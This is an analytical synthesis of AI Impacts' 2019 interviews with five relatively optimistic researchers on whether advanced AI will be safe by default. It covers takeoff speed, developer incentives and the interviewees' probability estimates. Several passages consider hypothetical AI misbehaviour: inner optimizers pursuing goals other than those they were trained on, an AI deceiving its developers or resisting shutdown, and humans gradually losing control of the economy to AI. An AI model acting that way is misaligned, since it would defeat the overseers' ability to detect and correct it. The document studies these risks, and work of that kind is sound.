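# Asya Bergal's synthesis of the AI Impacts interviews on whether AI will be safe by default

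## What was the interview project, and what did Bergal conclude from it?

In August and September 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, interviewed five researchers who were relatively hopeful that the technology would be safe. Asya Bergal led the work with Robert Long. According to the series' index page, *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, the aim was to explore the arguments for that hope. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020), published on 3 April, sets out what Bergal found noteworthy across the five conversations.

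"Safety by default" is the claim that advanced AI would probably be safe without extra effort from people specially worried about its long-term risks. Other researchers might still do plenty of safety work, and on this view their work would be enough. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave said that most research relevant to safety already came from people who had never heard of AI safety as a field and who wanted, for example, a robot to do what they asked.

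The pessimistic view already had organised support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky works. MIRI represents that view throughout the interviews, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made a related case. Fewer people argued for the optimistic view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano described a common attitude in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) that researchers will try a lot of things and it will probably work out. When the interviewers asked him for people who held that attitude and also understood MIRI's arguments, he had no good examples. Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, described the project as "documenting arguments from people who are relatively optimistic", which would at least let critics answer those arguments.

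The word "relatively" matters because the optimism depends on the comparison group. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah called himself optimistic compared with researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to try to do what their makers want, but possibly pessimistic compared with the general public. Christiano said his estimate of the danger was lower than that of everyone at MIRI but higher than that of almost everyone else in the world.

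| Interviewee | Position at the time | Date (2019) | Interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | PhD student, Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | 6 August | Bergal, Long, Sara Haxhia |
| Ernest Davis | Professor of computer science, New York University | 9 August | Long |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher on OpenAI's safety team | 13 August | Bergal, Long, Ronny Fernandez |
| Adam Gleave | PhD student, Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | 27 August | Bergal, Long |
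| Robin Hanson | Associate professor of economics, George Mason University | 5 September | Bergal, Long |

Shah, Christiano and Gleave worked on AI safety, while Davis and Hanson did not. Long approached Davis because Davis was an AI expert who had written a critical review of Bostrom's book. Hanson recalled in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he had started arguing about the subject more than a decade earlier with Yudkowsky, then his co-blogger.

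### The terms the interviewees used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. "Takeoff" is the transition from AGI to systems far beyond human ability. In a gradual takeoff, many intermediate systems appear. Shah's example was a system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then one four times as capable. In a discontinuous takeoff, few or no intermediate systems appear. For example, the world might have the system twice as capable as a human for a few months before someone deploys one that is ten thousand times as capable as a human.

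Interviewees often used "slow takeoff" to mean a gradual takeoff, which is misleading because a gradual takeoff may still happen in a short time. Gleave distinguished between gradual and slow. He expected no sudden jump, but found it plausible that the world economy would at some point double in six months without first having doubled in twenty-four months.

Several of the arguments concern prosaic AI, advanced AI that developers build by extending existing machine-learning methods. One worry about such systems is the inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Shah explained it with a computer search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe well. At first the search finds programs made of rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square or blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it may find a program that does its own search, playing every possible line through to the end and choosing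 the best move. Training could likewise produce a neural network that searches, and the goal it searches for might differ from the goal its developers trained it on. Shah compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, though humans often want other things.

A surface patch hides a fault's symptom so that developers can redeploy the system, but leaves the cause in place. An inside view is a judgement based on a problem's technical details, while an outside view starts from how similar problems have usually gone. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion, so it explains a disagreement.

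### How the conversations ran

The interview format developed during the project. Bergal told Shah at the start that the team had not really planned how it would talk to people. Long suggested a target proposition, that work to make AGI safer or more beneficial has extremely high value. Bergal immediately called that a little imprecise, because people disagree about which work has high value. Three days later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, Long asked whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort on work that "purports to reduce the risk from advanced artificial intelligence", and the rest of the interviews kept that wording.

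This question is about whether safety work is worth doing, and people who expect a good outcome can still disagree about that. Gleave said yes. Christiano thought the work was well worth the effort because so few people were doing it. Davis gave it very low priority compared with cybercrime and insecure internet-connected devices, and Hanson said it was probably the wrong time for whatever effort people were putting in. So the project's optimists include people who had made AI safety their career and people who thought the field was premature or misdirected.

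After presenting the proposition, the interviewers asked what probability the person gave it, how heavily each of their reasons weighed, and what evidence would change their mind. Gleave's interview follows this pattern most clearly, and he gave a percentage weight for each of his reasons. Some other interviews strayed from these questions. Christiano spent much of his time on his disagreements with MIRI, and Davis on why a very intelligent machine need not be a very powerful one.

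The wording of the credence question also varied. Bergal asked Shah how likely it was that things would go well by default, without additional safety research. She asked Gleave for the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm" in a world with no separate AI safety movement. Davis doubted that his version was well defined, since he couldn't clearly separate work on AI from work on making AI safe. Long then rephrased the question to be about a world without safety institutes or regulation.

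The interviewers set ethical disagreement aside. Shah began by naming two ethical views that make AI safety more important: longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the far future, and the total view in population ethics, which values a world by the sum of the wellbeing in it. He said that anyone who rejects them will care much less about AI safety. Long replied that the project was about empirical sources of disagreement, and he also excluded ethical ones when interviewing Christiano. AI Impacts then published lightly edited transcripts with the interviewees' permission, along with most of the audio of Hanson's interview.

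### Bergal's three takeaways

Bergal's first observation was that relative optimism often comes from two linked beliefs, that AGI will develop gradually and that people will fix problems as they find them. She wrote that all five researchers seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity. She also wrote that Shah's primary reason for optimism was that people will fix problems, and that Gleave and Christiano both mentioned this too. She thought this was "a pretty big crux". Her impression was that MIRI researchers expect human-level AI to arrive fast, perhaps discontinuously, and expect people who hit problems to have incentives to apply superficial fixes and redeploy. She suggested studying recent cases in which people in technology, especially machine learning, had corrected software faults, ideally when doing so went against their short-term profit.

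Her second takeaway was that many of the arguments did not rest on inside-view technical knowledge, although most of the people making them were technical researchers. Her two examples were the claims that AI researchers will stop and correct broken systems, and that AI advances through an accumulation of small improvements rather than a sudden decisive insight. Bergal's instinct was to defer to safety researchers about AGI, but she thought economists or sociologists might answer such questions better, or neuroscientists in the second case. She credited Hanson with trying to make the second claim measurable. He found that the few most-cited academic papers collect a fairly small share of all citations, which he took as a sign that research seldom advances in large steps.

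Shah later summarised four of the interviews (all but Davis's) for his newsletter, and his account of his own views supports Bergal on this point. He wrote that most of his optimism came from outside-view considerations and that his technical disagreements with pessimists added little to it.

The third takeaway was that people with views on AI risk engage too little with one another's reasoning, especially MIRI's. Gleave was bothered that he did not know why others disagreed with him. Shah did not clearly understand why MIRI expected a fast takeoff. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky and his allies, once they had funding and recognition, had stopped answering their most persistent critics. Christiano said that even people who tried hard to follow both sides mostly ended up understanding only one.

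### How well the transcripts support the post

Some of Bergal's generalisations hold up better than others. Readers can check each one against the eleven notes she attached to her post, most of which are long quotations.

The notes support the claim that all five seemed to expect no discontinuity with quotes from Shah, Gleave and Hanson and a link to a 2018 blog post by Christiano. They include nothing from Davis, so the accurate count would have been four out of five. Long asked Davis how far away human-level AI was, but not how abruptly it would arrive. Davis did say that the safety problem does not change in kind once a machine passes some level of intelligence, which is consistent with gradual progress but does not show that he expected it.

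The case for counting Christiano among those who expect people to fix problems is weaker. In the passage Bergal quotes in her note, he describes a common attitude in machine learning, that some problems will come up and "we'll probably solve them". He introduces it as a view to investigate and asks, "How right is that?" In the same passage he says that relying on a ton of trial and error "seems pretty bad". He supports Bergal's reading better earlier in the interview, where he gives a "reasonable chance" that, if there is a problem, people can cope with it just by trying, and lists this as one of several independent ways things could turn out well. So Christiano belongs on Bergal's list, but he is less committed to this view than her note suggests.

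The most specific claim in the post has the least support. Bergal says AI researchers will probably stop and correct broken systems "rather than hack around and redeploy them", and cites her notes on Shah, Gleave and Christiano. Only Shah says this, and he qualifies it with "presumably". Gleave's quoted remark is that the research community will try to solve safety problems and that far more people will work on them as they come nearer. He is predicting how much attention the problems will get, and researchers could give them that attention while still patching many broken systems. Bergal also reports, fairly, Gleave's complaint that the field gives too little attention to building reliable systems.

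Bergal's leading takeaway seems to generalise mainly from Shah's views. She had described his optimism in almost the same terms five months earlier, in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019). By contrast, in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), she traced much of Hanson's disagreement with the AI risk community to his belief that human-level AI is a century or more away.

Bergal called the wish for more engagement "universal and unprompted". Again Davis is missing from the notes, and his transcript contains no such wish; he said he had not followed the work of the AI safety teams very closely. "Unprompted" is also somewhat overstated. Gleave raised the matter himself when Long asked whether there was anything he wished they had covered, but Shah was answering a question about what would change his mind, and Christiano's remark followed a long series of questions about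 MIRI.

Bergal's post also has no takeaway about interviewees being relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk. Shah put this first when he listed the points his four interviewees agreed on, and Gleave gave it more weight than any other reason. Leaving it out makes the optimists sound more confident in AI developers, and less doubtful of those arguments, than several of them were.

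### What five interviews can establish

The interviews can show which reasons thoughtful optimists give, but not how common those reasons are among AI researchers, because AI Impacts chose the five interviewees because they were optimistic. The interviews also don't test whether the reasons are correct. The interviewees' circles overlapped too. Shah and Gleave were students at the same Berkeley centre, and Christiano and Hanson had each spent years debating MIRI's ideas.

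The lack of pessimists particularly weakens the discussion of cruxes. If a group of optimists all expect a gradual takeoff, that belief explains their optimism only if pessimists don't share it. For the pessimists' views, Bergal relied on her own impression of MIRI. Shah partly made up for this in his own case by saying he would be far more worried if he came to expect a sudden jump. In the other four interviews, no one says as directly that their optimism depends on the pace of takeoff.

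The interviewees were also optimistic about different things. A note in Shah's transcript limits his remarks to AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. Christiano's main estimate likewise covered only alignment failures and left out most of what people normally worry about. Davis thought serious harm from AI was fairly likely but attributed almost all of it to malicious people.

A later project avoided some of these limits but had others. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) held 17 semi-structured interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions that gradually changed and choosing people partly for the diversity of their opinions. That sample is better suited to showing disagreement within AI safety than a sample of five optimists. However, everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and the MIRI staff McLean approached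 were not available.

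## Why did the interviewees expect safety problems to be solved?

### Gradual takeoff and early warnings

Shah put more weight on gradual takeoff than on any other reason, and he gave the fullest account of why it should help. If AI improves through many intermediate systems, one too weak to cause extinction will probably misbehave before one strong enough to cause it does. Developers can then learn from the failure and build the next system differently. For this to work, the faults of weak systems have to resemble those of strong ones, and people have to recognise the faults and fix their causes, not just the symptoms. Shah said he expected people to disagree with him about whether the causes would be fixed.

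Bergal asked Shah whether people would recognize problems, because she had often heard the worry that a system will fail in ways nobody understands and that its developers will then deploy a bigger version that deceives them. Shah replied that if a system deliberately hid information, people would wonder why the information hadn't come up and would investigate. He admitted that they might mistake the deception for an ordinary error, and that he had no particular argument against this. But he was reassured that an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause extinction, because otherwise they would turn it off. He would be very surprised if no earlier system had tried deception in a less damaging case.

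He made an exception for the possibility that people will hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems that do the work better, until humans have little say in how it runs. This could happen without any early failures, so the argument from small failures doesn't cover it.

People may also see a fault without knowing how to fix it. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* describes a scenario in which AI grows more powerful over a decade or two while the accidents get worse each year. Some remedies fail and others make the systems less useful, so people keep experimenting with the more powerful designs. If AGI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, gradual progress does not remove the five-year shortfall. So Shah's argument also depends on the problem being reasonably easy, which gradual takeoff does not establish.

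### Hanson's case that progress is rarely lumpy

Hanson offers the most detailed reasons to expect gradual progress. He asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in one step that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, including next year, and people have to prepare now. If it needs many small steps, the total time might vary by only 10% either way, and people will see it coming.

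Hanson's evidence comes from other kinds of innovation. The most-cited papers receive a modest share of citations, and that share is much the same in every field and period. He also recalled data on the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. Locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement. Hanson said that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which smooths progress further. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, was a jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

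Hanson expects intelligence to follow the same pattern because he thinks it consists of many tools, most of them fairly specialised. If it had only a few large components, someone could find one and leap ahead. Humans came to dominate the planet quickly, which is the obvious counterexample, but he follows researchers who credit this to cultural evolution, in which people accumulate innovations by watching and copying one another. On that account, humans needed only modest improvements over chimpanzees in abilities such as observation and fine motor control, and no new brain architecture.

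Gleave also expected no jump. He told AI Impacts that AI had advanced through an accumulation of tricks and computing power, and that a sudden surplus of computing power was unlikely because well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it. He could imagine a surplus if funding collapsed and later returned, because hardware would have improved in the meantime.

The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* gives two counterexamples: Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which appeared in 2002 after the conjecture had gone unproved for a century, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Citations in mathematics and engineering also follow the usual pattern, so the pattern doesn't rule out occasional sudden advances.

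Shah, who agreed with most of Hanson's interview, raised a different difficulty in Alignment Newsletter 80, his summary of the interviews. He suspected that humans can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to process culture. Once AI nears human level in those abilities, it could start to beat humans at many tasks at about the same time, even if the abilities had improved steadily.

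Hanson said that experiments varying a system's architecture and the effort its builders put in could change his mind. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, progress will stay smooth, but if it improves performance a hundredfold, one team could suddenly pull far ahead. Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* proposes a simpler test, checking whether citations in recent machine-learning research are unusually concentrated.

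### Incentives to build safe systems

Shah thought institutions would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He rejected the analogy with nuclear deterrence for the same reason. A nuclear power can protect itself by threatening to destroy its rival, but a developer gets no such protection from an AI that might kill everyone, including the developer.

Bergal suggested that competition might push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Shah thought this "somewhat untrue". He argued in the newsletter that racing a little faster gives a developer slightly more control over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction, which isn't worth it for any developer, so the game-theoretic equilibrium is for all of them to be cautious. Racing would make more sense if a small lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough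 power to dominate everyone else, but under gradual takeoff he expected a lead to shift the balance of power only gradually. He would also worry more if the risk were real and some developers did not believe in it.

The argument depends heavily on that belief, because a developer who sees no danger has no reason to slow down. One reader of the newsletter pointed to the energy industry, much of which had played down climate change while making large profits. Shah answered that climate change does not affect energy executives much personally, whereas an AI catastrophe would. He agreed that his argument required common knowledge of the danger and that, other things being equal, disasters that spare people alive today are more likely, since people care less about preventing them. By then he had become less optimistic about overcoming race dynamics, mostly after talking to people at the Future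 of Humanity Institute and GovAI, an AI governance group.

Gleave's argument from incentives is based on profit rather than fear. Many valuable applications need AI that does what its users want, and developers can't always express that as a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. By 2019 researchers were turning to imitation learning, in which a system learns from human examples. The problems they were solving were much narrower than those that concern safety researchers, but Gleave expected them to broaden as AI improved.

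Yet Gleave also made the strongest complaint about the field's habits. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five performed superbly but could still fail in surprising ways, and he thought researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of rigorous engineering. He trusted aeronautical engineers more, though even their early systems have accidents. He did not expect AI researchers to focus on reliability until strong external or commercial pressure forced them to. His two positions are compatible if that pressure arrives in time. Customers will reject a robot that drops things, but they may not notice a fault that appears only in rare conditions or in much more capable systems.

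Shah cited fairness as an example of the field responding well. After people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers will study a fault, but not that developers will fix it before they deploy the next system. A reader of Bergal's post on the discussion site LessWrong objected that ordinary programmers do not stop and correct broken systems, and asked what would make AI developers more cautious.

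In a longer exchange under the newsletter, a reader challenged Shah's claim with the example of a popular method for generating images that left out whole classes of image. Researchers took a while to notice and then offered partial fixes. Shah replied that the field behaves this way only when the results don't immediately matter. The reader then cited the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, arguing that its engineers had added a workaround because the system could not tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Another example was an algorithm with a badly chosen objective that had misallocated extra medical care. Shah then narrowed his claim, saying he expected people to take the problem more seriously once they believed AGI was near and had seen an AI cause harm "deliberately". That prediction is more plausible, but it implies that the serious repairs would come when less time is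 left.

### Doubts about the case for risk

Some of the optimism came from a belief that the argument for danger was incomplete. Gleave could see how it led to a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, but he thought nobody had properly explained why humans would then die. The AI would have to outwit all of humanity, which would be working against it and would know a lot about how it worked. It would also start without property or legal protection. He could imagine the argument succeeding if people gave the AI a great deal of power, or if killing everyone turned out to be easy. He would worry more about AI if a very clever, malevolent human could kill everyone.

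Davis made a similar point more bluntly, telling AI Impacts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He countered that Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius from 2019 in their village. Long mentioned that a critic of Davis's book review had replied that a person sent back in time could gain a lot of power. According to AI Impacts' note to the transcript, the critic's traveller had modern technology as well as knowledge. The newcomer has different resources in the two examples, so the dispute is partly about what resources an AI would have.

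Davis also thought it "not really all that difficult" to build an AI that cannot stop people from turning it off. He made exceptions for a system that controls something like the power grid, where switching it off would be very damaging, and for a system that malicious people have designed to resist being turned off. The first exception matters more than he acknowledged, because people will want to give capable AI that kind of work.

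His third argument was that any AI with roughly human intelligence will need common sense, and so will see that there is no point in turning the world into paperclips. It needs only enough understanding to avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil things", not a final theory of ethics. This addresses the fear that an AI will misunderstand its instructions, but not the worry about inner optimizers, which is that an AI will understand what people want and pursue something else.

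Shah doubted the classic arguments for AI danger because they describe an AI with two separable parts, a goal and a general intelligence that can serve any goal. If the goal is wrong, such an AI seeks resources and resists being shut down, because both help it achieve almost any goal. He thought that training instead gives systems a collection of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, which they follow without asking what would earn the most. He expected that even in an inner optimizer, goal and intelligence would be mixed together, as they are in humans, who can be persuaded by other people to change their goals.

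Long asked why this made AI safer, and Shah said, "I don't know that it does". It mainly lowered his confidence in the existing arguments. Shah agreed when Sara Haxhia, another interviewer, pointed out that a human with enormous power could be dangerous without maximising anything.

Hanson objected to a newer argument, which he attributed to a post by Christiano, that delegating work to AI would go badly because the AI would be much smarter than the people it worked for. Economists have studied this relationship between a "principal" and an "agent" for decades, and Hanson said their work does not show that smarter agents make the problem worse. Christiano denied having made that argument. Shah thought it "crazy" to think that a principal's losses to a perfectly rational agent would stay bounded, and said he had looked for papers on this but had not found many.

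### Christiano's saving throws

Christiano presumed that things would go well because people will try to build AI that does what they want, and because few things can destroy a tenth of the future's expected value. If a hundred such things existed, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the value would remain, or about one part in 38,000. Readers of the newsletter disputed what this proves. If some possible worlds are fragile and others robust, nearly all the expected value lies in the robust ones. That is a reason to plan for the robust worlds, but it doesn't show that disaster is improbable. One reader gave the example of a person falling from a 90-storey building, who has most of their expected value in the cases where a net happens to be below but will still almost certainly die.

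His better argument does not depend on that presumption. Christiano told AI Impacts that humanity has several "saving throws", a gaming term for dice rolls that let a player escape harm. There may be no real problem. If there is one, people may cope just by trying. Researchers may solve it on paper in advance. If all that fails, people may decline to build AI that would destroy what they value. He added that even AI with the wrong goals might not be so bad, though this contributed little to his optimism.

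The chance that every throw fails depends heavily on whether the throws are independent. As an invented example, suppose there are four throws and each fails half the time. If they are independent, all four fail about 6% of the time. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with each throw failing a quarter of the time, or incompetent, with each failing three-quarters of the time. Each throw still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to 16%. Christiano recognised that people who are bad at solving alignment are also likely to be bad at agreeing not to build dangerous AI.

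He thought there was also an opposite effect, because the attempts can help one another even when none fully succeeds. For example, a partial theory makes trial and error work better, and a moderately convincing warning makes some developers more careful. Multiplying the chances of complete failure ignores this, so the true risk could be higher or lower than the result.

Christiano also thought that solvable problems tend to be fairly easy. He said that many randomly chosen problems about algorithms are impossible, but that people could solve many of the rest with a year of effort and many others with ten or a hundred years. A few failed attempts are therefore little evidence of how hard a problem is. He gave factoring large numbers as an exception. He expected this pattern to hold best for cleanly stated problems, and Shah doubted that alignment is one, since nobody can state it formally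 without intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". Christiano's partial answer was that if the clean versions prove impossible, a strong demonstration of that would help persuade people not to build the systems.

### Whether stronger systems will be easier to understand

Shah expected AI to become more interpretable as it became more capable, which would make early faults easier to spot. A narrow system can rely on features that humans ignore because they are useless for other tasks, but a system that handles a wide range of tasks needs features that work across all of them. Shah expected these general features to resemble human concepts such as objects, causes, three-dimensional space and deception.

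Shah described a technique that Chris Olah used on image classifiers. A researcher picks one unit in the network and adjusts an image until that unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image suggests what the unit detects, which in 2019 could be something as odd as "lemon tennis balls". Shah hoped that in a more capable system a researcher might find a unit that detects whether one speaker is trying to deceive another.

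Shah thought AI would eventually move beyond human concepts, but not by the time it was ten times as intelligent as a person. He thought people could ask AI at that level to help with its successors. He called much of this raw intuition. Long pointed out that people might understand a system and still cause a disaster with it, and Shah agreed.

### Which of these reasons are technical?

Bergal's post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum includes two examples of non-technical reasoning that are missing from the copy on AI Impacts' site. Christiano claims that many problems feel as hard as AI safety does now and still get solved within about ten years. Shah claims that evolution built very little into humans, so babies learn almost everything from experience. Bergal suggests that neuroscientists might judge "the latter case" better than safety researchers, and the longer list makes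 clear that this phrase refers to the claim about babies. Neuroscientists are far better placed to judge that claim than the claim that AI advances in small steps.

The claim about babies is a poor example of a reason for optimism, however. Shah used it to estimate when AGI might arrive, and said that if it proved wrong he would expect AGI later. The other reasons divide roughly like this:

| Reason | Held by | Who could best test it |
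|---|---|---|
| Developers will repair causes, not just symptoms | Shah; Gleave and Christiano in part | Sociologists and historians of technology |
| Developers will avoid reckless races | Shah | Economists and political scientists |
| Useful products require some alignment | Gleave | Economists and AI engineers |
| Progress comes in small steps | Hanson, Gleave | Economists of innovation |
| Solvable problems usually yield within decades | Christiano | Historians of mathematics and computing |
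| Intelligence alone gives limited power | Davis, Gleave | Historians and security specialists |
| People can build in off-switches and common sense | Davis | AI researchers and engineers |
| Systems will not divide into goal and intelligence | Shah | AI researchers |
| Stronger systems will use human concepts | Shah | AI researchers |

Bergal's observation best fits Shah, who called his arguments "sketchier" as he moved from gradual takeoff to interpretability and the structure of AI systems. It fits Christiano less well. He was optimistic about adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. He knew this method could miss a fault that appears only under a condition the model can easily detect but nobody can easily construct. He thought formal verification or interpretability might fill that gap, and judging whether they would takes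 technical knowledge.

Bergal had already put the point more strongly to Hanson, telling him that safety researchers' reasons for thinking AI more or less likely to be harmful looked "much more like economic arguments". She said there might be no particular reason to give their opinions extra weight, except that they had thought about the subject a little more. Hanson asked why the researchers didn't bring good economic arguments to economists for criticism. Bergal replied that the arguments existed only vaguely in people's heads.

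Still, evaluating the most important reason requires both social and technical expertise. A sociologist can study whether companies fix known faults when the fixes cost money. But whether developers will discover a deceptive system's faults depends on how such systems behave and what developers can detect. Shah could not fully answer this part of Bergal's objection.

### How Shah summarised the same interviews

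Shah found that he, Christiano, Gleave and Hanson agreed on three points. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. They were more optimistic about solving the problem later, when people would know more about it and have evidence from powerful systems. They also expected machine-learning researchers to try to fix the problem as that evidence appeared.

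Shah's list, like Bergal's first takeaway, includes gradual progress and the response of researchers, but he claims less about the response. Bergal wrote that people will fix problems as they find them, while Shah wrote only that the field "will actually try", which is closer to what Gleave said.

Bergal's post has no equivalent of Shah's second point, which connects arguments that otherwise look separate. Gleave expected later researchers to have far better tools, perhaps including systems that had already learned human concepts. Hanson thought useful safety work usually needs a concrete design, as when engineers work out how a particular nuclear plant could fail. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. Christiano expected more powerful systems to show whether the feared behaviour occurs. All three relied on evidence arriving in time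 to be used, so their arguments depend on gradual takeoff as much as Shah's does.

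## How likely did each interviewee think a good outcome was?

Four of the five interviewees gave numerical estimates, and Hanson did not. The estimates are in the interview transcripts but not in Bergal's post. All of them were rough guesses. Christiano told AI Impacts that his were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again. Shah settled on 90% but said it felt far too confident.

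| Interviewee | Figure | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | About 90% | Things go well | No further work by the AI safety field |
| Shah | About 70%, maybe more | "Doom" | AI goes from below human level to far above it within a week |
| Christiano | About 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | None; higher if AI comes soon |
| Gleave | About 10% | The safety problem is as hard as MIRI thinks | None stated |
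| Gleave | 20–30% | The problem gets solved by default | Developers are not completely careless |
| Gleave | 60–70% | Safety work may make a difference | None stated |
| Gleave | 60–70% | AI poses a significant risk of harm | Advanced AI exists, with no separate safety movement |
| Gleave | 30–40% | The same | The safety community grows at its 2019 pace (his median case) |
| Gleave | 10–20% | The same | Safety work succeeds as well as it could (his best case) |
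| Davis | Under 1% | Autonomous AI is one of humanity's major problems | Within 200 years |
| Hanson | None given | | |

Bergal asked Hanson how likely AI was to pose a significant risk of harm without the extra safety efforts. He replied that he worried about crying wolf. Enthusiasts had been saying for 50 years that the time for space colonisation had come, and he feared that early warnings about AI would likewise teach people to ignore a later, justified one.

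Readers could mistake two other numbers in AI Impacts' transcript for Hanson's estimate. His 1-in-200 chance per year was only an example of what it would mean for human-level AI to arrive in a single step. He also proposed a book about the future with one chapter of twenty on AI risk, but this was a suggestion about how futurists should divide their attention, not a 5% probability estimate. He had said earlier that people should study scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, but he wanted those with extreme consequences to get more than their share.

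### Why the figures cannot be ranked or averaged

The figures refer to different outcomes. Christiano estimated expected value lost, which includes futures in which people survive but live worse than they could have. By this measure, a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half both count as 10%. Gleave was answering a question about a "significant risk of harm", and a risk may never lead to harm. Davis's "major problem" could be one that society copes with.

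The estimates also rest on different assumptions. Gleave assumed that someone builds advanced AI, whereas Davis's figure also reflects the chance that nobody does so within 200 years. When Long pointed out to Davis that whether such AI arrives and whether it then causes trouble are two separate questions, Davis said only that he would be surprised by human-level AI within 50 years. For his 90%, Shah assumed that the AI safety field disappears but its existing work remains. Christiano did not say how much safety work he assumed for his 10%.

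Averaging Shah's implied 10% with Christiano's 10% and Davis's 1% would therefore not give the probability of any single outcome. The most a reader can conclude is that Davis put extinction from autonomous AI within 200 years below 1%, since extinction would be a major problem. Even that is hard to compare with Shah's figure, which has no time limit. Davis's estimate also excludes deliberate misuse, which Davis told AI Impacts was much more likely to cause serious harm.

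Shah's 90% had a comparability problem of its own. A forum commenter noticed that it had appeared in three wordings:

- Bergal's question was whether "things go well" by default, without additional safety research.
- Her post about the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, gave a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.
- The summary above the transcript in AI Impacts' interview says that AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even without additional intervention from current longtermists.

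The third claim is much narrower than the others. It leaves out bad futures in which people survive and disasters in which AI is not working against anyone. The commenter observed that if 90% were right for all three, almost every bad outcome from AI would have to be extinction caused by AI working against people, which seemed much too strong.

Shah replied that the third wording was best. By adversarial optimization he meant an AI pursuing one goal while humans want another, which brings them into conflict. He had asked AI Impacts to add the note limiting his remarks to that kind of risk. He said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. He also gave an example of how little one can learn from such numbers. His estimate was far from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but after they talked he thought they agreed on most things except how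 to combine the considerations into a number.

### Does Gleave's 60–70% contradict his optimism?

Early in his interview, Gleave said he was "reasonably optimistic" that things would work out okay even with no real safety community. He later gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without such a community. These statements contradict each other if the 60–70% is read as the chance of disaster.

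The contradiction disappears if he meant the words literally. If there is a 65% chance that AI poses a significant risk, and such a risk leads to harm 30% of the time, then harm follows in about 20% of cases and things work out in the other 80%. The 30% is invented, but any fairly low number would give a similar result. This reading also roughly matches his three-way split, in which the problem needs real work in 70–80% of cases.

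His next answers fit the literal reading less well. When asked how far dedicated efforts could lower the probability, he said 10–20% at best, because in the hardest version of the problem nobody would develop formally verified AI in time. That sounds like the probability of failing to solve the problem, and the lower end matches the 10% he gave to MIRI's version. He may have changed what he was estimating. The literal reading is still better for the 60–70%, because no other reading is consistent with his earlier remark, so quoting that figure as his probability of catastrophe would be misleading.

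Gleave's weights for his reasons are a different kind of percentage again, because they describe how much each reason contributed to his optimism. In the conversation he gave these weights:

- 40% to his doubts about the arguments for risk
- 20% to AI researchers solving the problem naturally
- 15–20% to people paying more attention as it comes nearer
- 10% to the hard version being unlikely
- 5% to the problem becoming easier

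He left the rest for things he had not mentioned. AI Impacts' summary rounds the weights to add up to exactly 100%, which doubles the last one from 5% to 10%.

### Probabilities about AGI itself

Some interviewees also estimated when or how AGI would arrive. According to AI Impacts' summary, Shah gave about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades. He gave a 30–40% chance that it would arrive in that time using roughly the techniques of 2019, and about a 70% chance that such a system would be an inner optimizer. Multiplying the last two estimates gives a 21–28% chance that such an inner optimizer would exist by about 2039. Shah agreed that this kind of system was a reason for worry, but he was still optimistic. When Bergal asked about the computing power needed, he admitted that he had no good reasons for his assumption and said he should perhaps lower his estimates.

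Gleave gave only a 10–20% chance that small changes to existing techniques would be enough for AGI. He gave 40–50% to the broader possibility that a typical 2019 AI researcher could read a PhD thesis describing AGI without too much work. He gave about a 50% chance that AGI would require something radically different. He would have been more hopeful if AGI were further away, because people would have more time to find the problems.

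### Three illustrative calculations

The interviewees did not build their figures into a model, so these calculations only show what the figures would imply if they fitted together.

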